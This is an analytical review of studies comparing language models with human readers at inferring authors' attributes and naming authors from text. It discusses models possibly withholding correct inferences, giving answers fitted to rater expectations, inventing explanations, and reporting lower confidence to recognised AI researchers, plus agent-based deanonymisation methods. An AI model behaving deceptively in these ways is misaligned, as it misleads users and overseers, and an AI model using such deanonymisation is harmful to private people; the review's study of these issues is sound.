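Training a model on human guesses can pass such errors on to it. Flekova and colleagues trained two word-counting classifiers on the same 2,607 users, one on the users' real sex and the other on the readers' majority vote. On more than 11,000 other users, the first was right 85.3% of the time and the second 83.4%. The readers had mistaken men for women more often than the reverse, and the classifier trained on their votes exaggerated this tendency. Men it labelled as women made up 9.9% of all the test users, compared with 6.9% for the classifier trained on the real labels.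 Both classifiers learned about authors only from this training. A language model, however, may already be able to infer that a writer is a boy when it is trained on raters' preference for "female", so it could learn to withhold the correct answer.

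## Personal attributes: models measured against people

A study can show that a model infers facts about authors more accurately than people do only if it has ground truth about the authors and guesses from people who read the same texts. Many studies of personal attributes have only one of these. Studies without ground truth measure how often the model agrees with human readers, while those without human readers measure how much the text reveals to the model, and a person might have noticed just as much.

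### When readers supply the labels

Staab and colleagues tested nine language models on 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. The models had to infer the users' age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, did best. Its first guess was correct 85.5% of the time, ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. One of its first three guesses was correct 95.2% of the time.

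The researchers who ran the study also decided the correct answers used to score the models. They read each profile, labeled what they could infer about the writer and rated their own certainty. The 85.5% covers the 1,066 labels on which they were at least "quite certain". Unlike the models, they could see which subreddit (Reddit forum) each comment came from and could use a search engine for the hardest cases.

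These labels are therefore human predictions, not ground truth. If a 34-year-old writes like someone of 50 and the labeller puts down 50, a model that correctly answers 34 is marked wrong. The labellers score 100% by definition, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-4's score of 85.5% is the rate at which it agreed with the labellers, who had more information than it did.

That is still impressive, because the human labellers didn't always agree. A second labeller labelled about a quarter of the data. Where both labellers were at least quite certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 labels, or 90%. This agreement rate and GPT-4's accuracy cover different sets of labels, but they are close enough to support the paper's claim of "near-expert human performance". On the 222 agreed labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 92.7%, either because those profiles were easier or because some of the other labels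 were wrong.

The paper also claims that models sometimes surpass the human labellers. Its best evidence is 51 labels that people could infer only from subreddit names, such as r/Houston. GPT-4 inferred many of them from the comments alone. These cases matter more here than the headline figure because each label comes from information outside the text the model read, as ground truth should, and the labellers had not found enough in that text to infer it.

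The 51 labels are still weak evidence, and they make up only about 4% of the dataset. A post in r/Houston doesn't prove that the writer lives there, since people also ask about cities they plan to visit or have left. The paper gives no figure for "many". The labellers had already seen the forum names, so we don't know what they would have guessed without them. A blind guess is also often right when an attribute has only two values. A proper test would require new readers to guess the attributes from the comments alone.

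Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser from Microsoft, which replaced names, places, organisations, dates and numbers with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. Across the five attributes in this test, its accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the labels that people had found easiest, but only from 69% to 62% on the hardest. GPT-4 evidently inferred a lot from regional slang and local context, which the anonymiser left in place. The study did not test people on the anonymised comments, so GPT-4's accuracy on them can't be compared with human accuracy.

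The evidence on speed and cost is firmer. People took about 112 hours to label the profiles. Staab and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 was 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster, which would cut the job to about 28 minutes. It is faster partly because one person can run several copies of the model at once.

An appendix to the paper comes closer to a test against the truth. It uses 1,900 Twitter users from a 2018 author-profiling competition, each with 100 tweets and a gender label. GPT-4 identified the gender of 90.2% of them correctly. The best program in the competition, trained on 3,000 labelled users, reached 82.2% on a different set of users. The appendix has no human readers for comparison. In the experiments by Nguyen and by Flekova, the majority votes of human readers were correct for 84% and 86% of users, but those readers saw far fewer tweets, by different users. GPT-4 may have been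 better than a panel of readers at this task, but these figures can't establish it.

### Base rates and Brier scores

An informal experiment from 2024 tested GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, on text from dating profiles written on OkCupid in 2012, with about 300 words per person. The labels for gender, sexuality, education, ethnicity and age came from what the users had stated on the site, not from readers' judgments. GPT-3.5 was right about gender 86% of the time.

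A figure like that has to be judged against the base rate, which is how common each answer is in the group. Men and women were almost equally common in the sample, so always guessing the more common sex would have been right only 50.4% of the time. For sexuality, always guessing "straight" would have been right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right 67% of the time. Of every 100 writers, it mislabelled about 33. At most 7 of those could have been gay or bisexual, so at least 26 were straight. In terms of Bayes' rule, the model may have started from odds that were far too even, so that weak cues were enough to change its answer.

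Accuracy also ignores how sure the model was. The experimenters therefore took the probability that GPT-3.5 gave to each possible answer and calculated a Brier score:

Brier score = Σₖ (pₖ − oₖ)²

Here pₖ is the probability the model gave to answer k, and oₖ is 1 if that answer is true and 0 if it isn't. The score for a whole test is the average over all authors, and lower is better. With two possible answers, giving each 50% scores 0.5 whichever is true. Putting 90% on the right answer scores 0.02, and putting 90% on the wrong one scores 1.62. Complete certainty in a wrong answer gets the worst possible score, 2.

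In the table, the baseline accuracy comes from always giving the most common answer, and the baseline Brier score comes from always using the population's percentages as the probabilities. The last column shows GPT-3.5's score after recalibration, which replaces each probability the model gives with one closer to how often the model is right when it gives that probability.

| Attribute | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Baseline Brier | GPT-3.5 Brier | Recalibrated Brier |
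|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Education | 55.6% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Age (up to 30, or older) | 53.2% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Sexuality | 93% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

On age, GPT-3.5 was right more often than the baseline but had a slightly worse Brier score, because it was too confident when it was wrong. It was also overconfident about gender. A forecaster who is right 86% of the time would score 0.28 by always claiming certainty, almost exactly what GPT-3.5 scored, and 0.24 by always giving a probability of 86%. The recalibrated score of 0.17 is better than either, which suggests that GPT-3.5 did assign higher probabilities to the guesses that were more likely to be right, and that the only problem was that its probabilities were too extreme.

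In the sexuality row, a 93% majority implies a baseline Brier score of about 0.13, but the published baseline score is 0.29, so one of the two published baselines may be wrong. GPT-3.5's original score is worse than both Brier baselines. Its recalibrated score beats 0.29 but not 0.13, so it's unclear whether the model inferred anything useful about sexuality from these profiles.

The experimenters tested whether the result on gender came from giveaway words or from memorised profiles. Dropping profiles that contained words that give away the writer's sex lowered accuracy only from 90% to 88%. Accuracy was 80% on student essays too recent to be in GPT-3.5's training data, so the model hadn't just memorised old dating profiles. Accuracy may have been lower there partly because essays on set topics reveal less about the writer. No human readers took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether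 86% is better than a person would do.

### Political party from a single tweet

Politicians are convenient for this test because their party is on the public record. *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (Törnberg, 2024) used 500 tweets that US senators posted in the two months before the 2020 election, half from each party. The sample excluded replies, retweets, tweets with links and tweets under 100 characters. GPT-4, crowd workers and three researchers with doctorates in political science or related fields received the same instructions to use their knowledge of US politics and guess whether the poster was a Democrat or a Republican.

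| Who guessed | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.4% |
| Majority of the three experts | 86.0% |
| Most common answer of ten crowd workers | 85.4% |
| Average expert | 83.0% |
| BERT, a smaller language model trained on 10,000 labelled tweets | 80.8% |
| Average crowd worker | 80.4% |
| Word-counting program trained on the same tweets | 79.2% |

Törnberg points out that most research on models as annotators treats human answers as correct, so it can't show how models compare with people. Törnberg's study could count errors by both, and GPT-4 was wrong less than half as often as the experts' majority vote.

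A bigger panel would probably not have closed the gap. If three experts who were each right 83% of the time made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 92% of the time. It was right 86% of the time, so the experts must often have misjudged the same tweets. Some of those tweets, such as a birthday greeting to a member of staff, probably contained no evidence anyone could use. But GPT-4 classified 467 tweets correctly and the experts' majority 430, so GPT-4 must have been right on at least 37 tweets that the majority got wrong.

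One of the tweets praised Down Syndrome Awareness Month. Two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowd workers guessed that a Democrat had written it, probably because they associate Democrats with minority rights. GPT-4 correctly answered "Republican". When Törnberg asked why, its explanation was that Republicans sometimes connect support for people with Down syndrome to their opposition to abortion. Törnberg cautions that such explanations may be rationalisations after the fact. Törnberg found no tweet for which the human raters agreed on the right answer and GPT-4 gave the wrong one.

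This tweet is in the disagreement set, the texts on which the model's best guess differs from the human-predicted answer. However, the cue resembles the hook turn, because most people who follow American politics would see the connection with abortion once somebody pointed it out.

How far the result applies to people in general depends on who the readers were. *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (Törnberg, 2023), an earlier version of the study, used two experts, neither of whom worked specifically on US politics. A congressional reporter might well have done better than they did, especially with time to look things up. The earlier version also describes a trial run in which crowd workers, without strict quality checks, did no better than chance. For the real test, Törnberg admitted only workers with a strong record and discarded the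 answers of anyone who failed a control question. If the workers from the trial run had been the only human baseline, the study would have reported a gap of more than 40 points.

The senators are also unusual authors because they want readers to know which side they are on. Their staff may have written some of the tweets, in which case the attribute belongs to the account and not to the writer. GPT-4 may also have seen some of the tweets in training with the senator's name attached. Törnberg also tested GPT-4 on politicians in ten other countries, where it beat the trained programs every time, but human readers took part only in the American test. Even so, GPT-4 was more accurate than the human readers on identical texts with known answers.

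### A patient's race from nursing notes

Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) also had both ground truth and human readers in *Write It Like You See It*, but they studied an attribute of the person described, not of the writer. They took nurses' notes about hospital patients, deleted words that stated the patient's race, and trained programs to tell Black patients from White ones. The ground truth was the race patients had reported to the hospital. None of the programs was a chatbot. The best one counted words, and the one language model they trained was small by today's standards.

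On records from a hospital in Boston, the best program reached an AUC of 0.83. Given one randomly chosen Black patient and one randomly chosen White patient, it would assign the Black patient the higher probability of being Black 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The AUC was still 0.73 after Adam and colleagues removed the 25 most predictive words for each race. They then asked 42 physicians to judge ten of the notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time and called about three quarters of their answers complete guesses. They were right on only 40% of the 43 answers for which they said they had "some idea".

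The best program's 83% and the physicians' 54% come from different tasks, so they don't show that the program was far better. The program read everything the nurses had written about a patient, an average of about 24 notes in the Boston data, while the physicians judged single notes. More importantly, Adam and colleagues had chosen the physicians' ten notes so that their model was right about four, wrong about four and unsure about two. The model's accuracy on those notes was therefore between 40% and 60%. The physicians' 54% falls within that range, so there is no sign that the model did better on the texts both of them read.

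The experiment shows that physicians can infer almost nothing about race from one redacted note. Adam and colleagues go further and argue that doctors couldn't tell whether a model was relying on race, even with software that highlighted the words it used. Some of those words support the argument. A doctor would normally read "reddened", "pale" and "bruising" as plain symptoms, but they pointed to White patients, perhaps because nurses notice or record such signs less often on darker skin. But "sickle", from sickle-cell disease, was among the clues that pointed to Black patients, and any doctor would understand that connection. The survey didn't show the physicians which words the model had used, so it didn't test how well they could check its answer.

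The physicians also agreed with one another barely more than expected by chance, so a human simulator would rarely have a definite wrong answer to copy from them.

### Newer models and where their labels come from

Tests on more recent models often face the same shortage of ground truth. *SPARC* (2026), which introduces a collection of transcribed speech, reviews where existing collections of social media text get their labels. Staab and colleagues kept their hand-labelled Reddit profiles private because real people had written them. RedDust covers more than 300,000 Reddit users and takes its labels from users' statements about themselves. SynthPAI avoids the privacy problem by using over 7,800 comments that language models wrote as invented people.

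Self-descriptions are good evidence of an author's attributes if the test hides them from the model. Labels for invented people are less reliable. If a language model writes as a 50-year-old nurse, the label "50" is the age it was assigned, and another model may guess that age because both have the same idea of how 50-year-old nurses write. SynthPAI's creators checked their conclusions against real data, but a high score on SynthPAI still does not measure how well a model infers facts about real authors.

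*Stop Tracking Me!* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models infer personal attributes before testing ways to prevent it. On 525 synthetic comments released by Staab and colleagues, GPT-4o was right 71.2% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, 68.4%. On SynthPAI, they scored 70.6% and 67.5%. The original GPT-4 scored 73.7% on the 525 comments in 2023, with the small advantage of seeing the question that each comment answered. These results show no improvement in the later models, though synthetic labels may limit the scores models can reach and so hide any progress.

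Other recent results have similar limits. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), GPT-4o and models from Google and DeepSeek identified users' broad occupations 68–78% of the time and narrower ones 56–62% of the time. The paper recruited people to judge whether generated tweets looked authentic, not to infer occupations. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) found that even simple classifiers often beat a naive guess about Reddit users' gender, country or personality type, which is much easier than beating a person. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), a predictor that saw only a tiny sample of a Qwen model's internal state estimated age to within five years for 47.7% of SynthPAI's 300 authors, compared with 24.0% for a guess based on the median age. The state evidently held information about age, but SynthPAI's authors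 are invented people whose ages were assigned to them.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tests some of the strongest models of mid-2026 on texts by real authors whose ages were recorded. Each model had to match three exam answers about happiness to a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The texts go against stereotype: the youngest writer gave the most formal answer and the oldest mostly wrote about ice hockey. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76% and GPT-5.6 Sol 63%, but Grok 4.5 (35%), GPT-4o (25%) and DeepSeek V4 (23%) did no better than chance. DeepSeek V4 reported an average confidence of 88%, higher than Claude Fable 5's 67%.

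These percentages come from giving each model the same three texts repeatedly, so they measure how reliably it solves one matching task, not how often it would be right about new writers. The task is also much harder without the list of options. When the models had to estimate the 17-year-old's age without one, Gemini 3.1 Pro came close in 33% of its attempts and Claude Fable 5 in 26%, while the three weakest models never did. In the matching test, DeepSeek V4 usually attributed the teenager's answer to the 28-year-old woman, the sort of mistake a reader who associates formality with maturity would make.

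In a recent study, Gloire and Mitra gave a model and 20 graduate researchers the same test, though the task was to identify the author by ranking five candidates. Each ranking scored 1 if the true author came first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on. The model averaged 0.623 and the researchers averaged 0.36. Random rankings would average about 0.46, so part of the model's lead comes from the researchers scoring below chance.

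The verdicts below concern accuracy about personal attributes, and "more accurate" applies only to the readers who took part.

| Study | Attribute and text | Source of labels | Human comparison | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues, Reddit | Eight attributes, 520 profiles | The researchers' own reading | The same researchers, with forum names and web search | GPT-4 matched 85.5% of labels | Cheaper and nearly equal; could not have shown greater accuracy |
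| Staab and colleagues, Twitter | Gender, 100 tweets per user | Competition's gender labels | None | GPT-4 90.2% | More accurate than earlier programs; no verdict on people |
| Dating-profile experiment, 2024 | Five attributes, about 300 words per person | Users' own statements | None | GPT-3.5 86% on gender, 67% on sexuality | No verdict on people; worse than the base rate on sexuality |
| Törnberg | Party, one tweet | Public record | Three experts and ten crowd workers per tweet | GPT-4 93.4%, experts' majority 86.0% | More accurate |
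| Adam and colleagues | Patient's race, nursing notes | Patients' own statements | 42 physicians, ten selected notes | Program's AUC 0.83, physicians 54% correct | Not comparable; about equal on the ten notes |
| Yan and colleagues | Several attributes, synthetic comments | Invented profiles | None | GPT-4o about 71%, Gemini 2.5 Pro about 68% | No verdict on people |
| *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* | Age and gender, three exam answers | Details recorded at collection | None | From 23% to 94%, depending on the model | No verdict on people |

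## Naming the author

A name is the most specific author attribute. A reader can infer other attributes, such as age, from a stranger's text alone, but naming the writer also requires knowing or finding information linked to that name.

An early example comes from LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. A pseudonymous writer called janus, who experiments with language models, gave a comment by the essayist Gwern Branwen, followed by the start of a byline, to gpt-4-base, the base model behind GPT-4. The model assigned about 92% probability to "gwern" or "Gwern" coming next. *Language Models Model Us* (2024), the write-up of the dating-profile experiment, describes the text as a 300-word comment. It also credits janus with the word "truesight" for such inferences and says that, as far as its author knows, the word first appeared on Twitter.

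janus ran the same test on a comment by Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, from the same discussion. The model ranked "Beth" fourth, with a probability of 5.9%. That looks like a failure, but the model had given "Beth" a probability about 1,100 times lower after reading Gwern's comment. The same comparison for "gw", the first piece of "gwern", gives a factor of only about 35. Barnes's comment therefore raised the probability of the right name by a larger factor than Gwern's did. It still didn't make her the first guess because her name started from far lower odds. Gwern, who had posted more than 11,000 comments on LessWrong, was a plausible guess for almost anything there, and the model gave "gw" 2.4% even for the comment Barnes wrote.

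A weaker base model with the same training cutoff raised the probability of the right name only about fourfold for each comment. Chat models are biased towards famous people. When another user gave Barnes's comment to the chat version of GPT-4, its guesses included Eliezer Yudkowsky, Timnit Gebru and Sam Altman, who are much better known than she is.

### Claude Opus 4.7 and unpublished drafts

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave 125 words of an unpublished draft about a Ukrainian television comedy to Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's newest model. Claude named her as the most likely author, she reports in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matthew Yglesias, and Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander.

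Piper checked whether Claude was getting her name from her account. She had turned off its memory and used incognito mode. She got the same answer when she sent the text through the API, the interface for programmers, and a friend got it on his own computer. These checks matter because Claude still has access to a user's saved preferences in incognito mode. When one reader tried to repeat the test, Claude kept naming Yglesias and Alexander. He then noticed that both were on a list of writers in his preferences. After he deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper.

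A draft about politics is an easy case, since few people write political columns and Piper has published many. She therefore tried other kinds of writing. Claude named her from a school progress report, a film review, and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It also named her from a fantasy novel, though it needed about 500 words. ChatGPT named her from the film review and the application essay too. The essay describes a round of competitive debating, which Piper concedes may have been a clue.

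Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reported that its writer Tom Chivers had replicated Piper's finding with a passage from his 2019 book. His result is much weaker evidence, because the published book may be in the training data with his name on it. Claude could have memorized the passage, which it could not have done with Piper's drafts.

In *Claude knows who you are*, Patrick Stevens (2026) describes himself as one of the most minor internet personalities who has written anything online. He gave Claude two new paragraphs about a move in Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a subject he had hardly ever mentioned in public, and reports that it reliably named him. The subject can't have helped much, so style is a more likely explanation here than in most of Piper's tests. But his prompt also told Claude that it had often identified him before from his published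 writing, which rules out most people, including everyone who has never published anything. Stevens couldn't get Claude to name him from this introduction alone, so the paragraphs helped, but he doesn't report how often they worked without it.

Another blogger posted a replication on LessWrong using two passages from unpublished blog drafts and an email to the board of a dance organisation. Claude Opus 4.7, ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each named him as the author of all three texts. All three models failed to identify him from four drafts of his college application essays from 2003, although these were 332 to 602 words long. He suspects that his style has changed more than Piper's. His adult writing also returns to subjects he is known for, which his essays at 18 would not contain.

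Other people had less success. One LessWrong user reported four correct identifications and four failures, and thought the subject matter explained the successes. None of the testers changed the style while keeping the content, or the reverse, so this explanation is hard to rule out for any of these texts.

### Fame and default guesses

Piper also gave Claude passages by friends who publish little under their own names, and it couldn't identify the writers. When given one friend's messages from a private chat group, it guessed two other members, one of whom was Piper. She takes this as a sign of how much style friends share. Mills (2026) is more sceptical in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, arguing that Piper is the best-known writer in a particular niche, so a model that recognises the niche and names its most famous member will be right whenever the text is hers.

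Claude couldn't identify Mills from a recent published post, even though he had blogged under his own name for over ten years and the text he pasted in included the blog's title. One of his readers, who had hundreds of pages of technical writing online, reported that Claude was hopeless at identifying him from his travel writing, even when told his academic field.

Default guessing can explain the friend's messages but probably not all of Piper's results. If Claude answered "Kelsey Piper" for one in three texts of any kind, it would get all five of the texts described above right by luck about once in 243 attempts. It would need to name her for most texts to have a good chance of getting all five right, and its answers for her friends show that it doesn't name her every time. A novel and a teenager's essay are also outside the niche that made her famous. Still, nobody counted how often Claude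 names Piper for texts she didn't write, so we can't work out how much a correct answer means.

A reader of Piper's article suggested a different default. Piper often asks new models to guess who wrote a text, so a model trained on her accounts of this might associate the task with her name. If that were the whole explanation, the model should also have named her when the text was by Stevens or the LessWrong blogger.

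The *'truesight (stylometry)' directory* (2023), a bibliography on Gwern's website, lists several similar self-reports from 2026, mostly from LessWrong. There is also a selection effect, because the site's users write a great deal in public and people whom Claude fails to recognise have less reason to post about it. These reports establish that models can name some writers from new text, but we can't calculate a success rate from them.

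Recognition could also interfere with experiments on honesty. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) found that some models, including Claude Sonnet 5, can report lower confidence about their own behaviour when they infer that the user is an AI researcher they recognise. The effect varied between models and people. A widely published researcher might therefore get different answers than an unknown person asking the same question.

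### Accuracy on thousands of texts

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on far more texts. The models had to name the author of one text at a time, without web access, a list of candidates or other writing samples. These are the results for Claude Fable 5.2.

| Texts | Named correctly |
|---|---|
| 15,000 anonymous reviews for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference | 55% |
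| Reviews from *Nature* journals | 78% |
| Comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year | 69% (username) |
| Research preprints | 46% (any one of the authors counts) |
| Stories by authors with over a million ratings on Goodreads | 15 out of 15 |

The model can't have memorised these texts the way it might have memorised Chivers's book, because the conference reviews had never been public and the other texts appeared after its training data ended. Default guessing can't explain the 55% either. So many people wrote the reviews that repeatedly naming a few famous researchers would nearly always be wrong.

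When Fable 5.2 reported a confidence of 25% or more, it named the right author 87% of the time, so a user could often tell which of its answers to trust.

Whether a model could name a writer depended heavily on how familiar it already was with that person. Desai and colleagues couldn't inspect the companies' training data, so they gave Claude Opus 5.5 each author's name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with them. It correctly named the writer for 92% of stories by authors it rated highly familiar, 20% of those by authors it rated moderately familiar, and none of the 91 by authors it rated unfamiliar. Across all kinds of text, it was right less than 2% of the time about people it rated completely unfamiliar.

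This agrees with both Piper and Mills. Models recognise new text by people whose writing they have learned, and fail on almost everyone else. But Mills's explanation is too narrow, because 55% of the reviewers at a conference can't all be the most famous writer in a niche. To be recognised, a writer seems to need a body of signed writing more than fame. Many of these reviewers would be unknown to the public, but they have published papers.

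More reasoning helped mainly in the middle of the familiarity range. For Reddit users whom Fable 5.2 rated very familiar, accuracy was 88% at low effort and 89% at maximum effort. For those it rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% to 38%. A test at low effort would have missed most of what the model could work out about less familiar people. The casual trials in which a model failed after one quick question may also have missed much of what it could work out.

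A correct name doesn't show that the model relied on style. A peer review can reveal its writer through specialist knowledge or through the papers it tells the authors to cite, and a colleague could follow such clues once someone pointed them out. To separate recognition from inference, *Truesight* recommends recruiting some private authors who have never been in the training data and testing them separately from public ones. The model's score for naming private authors should be close to zero unless it can search. For age or native language, the private authors would give the most useful score.

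### Finding people through search

A model that doesn't recognise a writer can search for them instead. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a description of an online user and let the agents search the web for that person.

For their main test, Lermen and colleagues chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so their identities could be checked. The researchers summarised what each person had posted and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. A language-model agent then correctly identified 226 of the users, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise nearly always declined to answer, so 90% of the names it gave were right.

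The agent worked from summaries of facts such as career history and interests, so writing style can hardly have been the main clue. Combining such facts narrows down who the author could be. Someone may mention an employer in one post, a city in another and an unusual hobby in a third, and only a few people fit all three.

Lermen and colleagues say that models threaten anonymity by making identification cheaper, not necessarily by exceeding human capability. In their view, a skilled investigator would also recognise the signals. They put the cost at $1 to $4 per profile and say that the agents do in minutes what could take a person hours. The study is therefore strong evidence that models make identification cheaper, but its explanation of the result counts against treating it as superhuman inference.

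The 67% probably overstates how many pseudonymous people an agent could identify. As Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page may not care about anonymity and may reveal more than usual. They also tested the agent on transcripts of scientists discussing their use of AI, for which nobody had a list of right answers. The agent named 11 of the 33 scientists who had described their past research. Lermen and colleagues checked the names by hand and judged nine correct, but couldn't be certain.

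The researchers also built an automated matching system that could run on much larger collections. With at most 1% of its matches wrong, it linked 45.1% of the Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for an older method. On a harder task, matching Reddit users across different film forums, it found only 2.8% of the matches. The older method was also a computer program, so these results don't show how the system compares with people.

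Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, used a model to find texts by the same author among tens of thousands of candidates, including anonymised reviews. They report accuracy well above chance. The method compares two texts directly, so it could work even for a writer the model has never encountered, but it produces a name only if one of the texts is signed.

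### Five candidates and twenty researchers

Gloire and Mitra compared Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model from Alibaba, with 20 graduate researchers who ranked each paper's possible authors from its title and abstract. The four wrong candidates for each paper worked on similar topics. The table compares the full results with those expected from random ranking.

| Position of the true author | Researchers | Random ranking | Qwen2.5-72B |
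|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11% | 20% | 42% |
| First or second | 23% | 40% | 62% |
| In the first three | 41% | 60% | 76% |
| In the first four | 61% | 80% | 88% |

Gloire and Mitra describe the difference between the researchers' 11% and the model's 42% as a nearly fourfold improvement. But the researchers scored below chance, which accounts for about half of that ratio. The model's score is roughly double what random ranking would achieve.

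The human figure is based on only about 100 judgements, five per person. If those judgements were independent guesses, the chance of 11 or fewer being right would be about 1.3%. The researchers' average ranking score was 0.36, and its 95% confidence interval of 0.31 to 0.41 is entirely below the 0.46 expected from random ranking. Bad luck is therefore unlikely to explain the low scores if the judgements were independent.

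The errors may not have been independent. If all 20 people read the same five papers, one paper with a misleading candidate could have produced up to 20 of the errors. Gloire and Mitra say how many papers each person read, but not how many different papers there were. The scoring could also have lowered the result. Participants gave each candidate a confidence score, which determined the rankings. If the true author was ranked last among candidates with equal scores, people with no idea who wrote the paper would appear to do worse than chance.

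A preference for familiar names does not easily explain the below-chance score of 11%. In the main tests, the "true author" was the last person listed on the paper, who in machine learning is often the senior member of the group, so favouring well-known names should have helped at least some of the time. The score remains unexplained, and it would be unwise to treat it as a measure of what researchers can do.

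Only the form of the question was the same for the researchers and the model, although Gloire and Mitra write that both worked under "identical conditions". The researchers saw a small number of machine-learning papers, while the model's 42% comes from thousands of papers in many fields, some easier than others. The shortest list of names that held half of the model's confidence included the true author for about 66% of medical papers and 58% of computer science papers. The researchers' lists, made in the same way, averaged 1.94 names and included the true author 22% of the time, compared with about 40% for two names picked at random. The model probably would have beaten these 20 people on the papers they saw, but the study doesn't report that comparison.

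The model also may not have inferred anything from the writing. Gloire and Mitra say that they excluded stylistic cues, but an unaltered abstract still has a style, and the last-listed author may not have written any of it. Their results suggest that the model mostly matched topics to names. It ranked the true author first 69% of the time when the four wrong candidates came from a random pool across academic fields. When the wrong candidates were the closest matches in topic, a similar model, Llama 3 70B, did so 37% of the time.

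Both models finished training in 2023, and the papers appeared in 2024 and 2025. Gloire and Mitra removed papers with earlier preprints and found that they had missed only one in a sample of 200, so the models are unlikely to have memorised many of the answers. But the training data could still have included the candidates' earlier work. Graduate students who had never heard of a candidate had no comparable information, so a fair test would give them each candidate's list of publications. Many could then match an abstract to the person who had written four papers on the same problem.

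Gloire and Mitra first asked the models to name authors without a list, but dropped this approach because the answers were sparse and inconsistent. Desai and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 46% on research papers, which suggests that newer models are much better at this, even though naming any one of a paper's authors is easier than naming the last.

### Which readers a model exceeds

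Some people can also recognise a writer from a paragraph. An editor who has worked with Piper for years might name her from 125 words about television, and a researcher may recognise a close colleague's reviews at once. But each knows perhaps a few dozen writers this well, while a model that can identify who wrote thousands of reviews must in some sense be able to recognise thousands of writers. No one person could plausibly match Fable 5.2's 55% across an entire conference.

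If each review went to a panel of people who had worked with its author, they could recognise a large share of the authors, but nobody knows whether that share would be above or below the model's 55%. Assembling the panel would require knowing the authors in advance, so in practice the model covers far more writers. That supports the claim that models exceed any single reader at naming published writers, but it doesn't show that a model notices more in a given text than the people who know its author best.

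Names have another drawback for studying honest reporting, because a typical reader of Piper's draft would answer "I don't know", which gives a human simulator no wrong name to copy. If readers were given a list of candidates, most might choose the same famous name, and the simulator could then copy that wrong answer. The researchers in Gloire and Mitra's study could have made the same wrong choices as each other, but we would need their votes on each paper to know.

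## What the model infers and what it says

Nearly all the accuracy figures so far come from asking a model a question and marking its answer. This shows the answer a user would get, but it can miss what the model inferred, because training on ratings also shapes how a chat model replies.

### Four ways an answer can differ from the inference

Suppose a chat model has inferred from the message about the robots that the writer lives in South Africa, and someone asks it where the writer lives. The table gives an imaginary reply for each way the answer could differ from the inference.

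| Reason for the difference | Reply |
|---|---|
| Refusal on privacy grounds | "I'd rather not guess where a private person lives." |
| False belief that the task is impossible | "Nobody could tell that from one sentence." |
| Answer fitted to what people expect | "San Francisco." |
| Explanation invented afterwards | "South Africa, because long commutes are typical there." |

In the bottom row the answer is right and only the reason is false.

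Claude's reluctance to name authors may involve both refusal and a false belief that it can't. Stevens writes that some people who tried his prompt had to encourage Claude for a turn before it would answer. He says this is because naming a stranger comes close to violating privacy and because Claude "really strongly believes that it's incapable" of doing it. Such a belief would be easy to explain, since much of the training text about language models dates from when they couldn't name anyone. But "I can't do that" is also a polite way to decline, and raters may have preferred it to a blunt refusal.

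Different prompts could distinguish a model's false belief about its ability from a privacy objection. Telling the model that it has succeeded before should correct the belief, while telling it that the author consents should weaken the objection. Stevens's prompt does both, so his result doesn't show which mattered. He also reports that Claude says it knows nothing about him when asked in a separate chat. Claude has none of his writing in that chat, so its answer isn't a false denial.

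A fitted answer is harder to notice than a refusal because it looks like an ordinary guess. A model that never made the connection with South Africa could also reply "San Francisco". To tell the two cases apart, a researcher needs a measure of the inference that doesn't depend on the reply.

Invented explanations are the best documented of the four in ordinary use. In The Argument, Piper calls the reasons that models gave for naming her "often absolute nonsense". Claude justified its answer about her film review by claiming that effective altruists famously love *To Be or Not to Be*, which she doubts. ChatGPT said her college application essay was clearly the work of someone who would go on to explain complex policy ideas for a living. Piper thinks the models pick up tics in her prose and then make up a deduction to explain the result. The bad explanations show that the stated reasons are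 unreliable, but not that style was the real cause.

One of her readers had asked Claude about this. Claude told him that it keeps no memory of its mental state while answering, so it has to construct a plausible reason later. This is another model explanation of its own behaviour and deserves no more trust than the others. It is also too simple, because a transformer can draw on its activations from earlier words when producing later ones.

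### Measuring the inference

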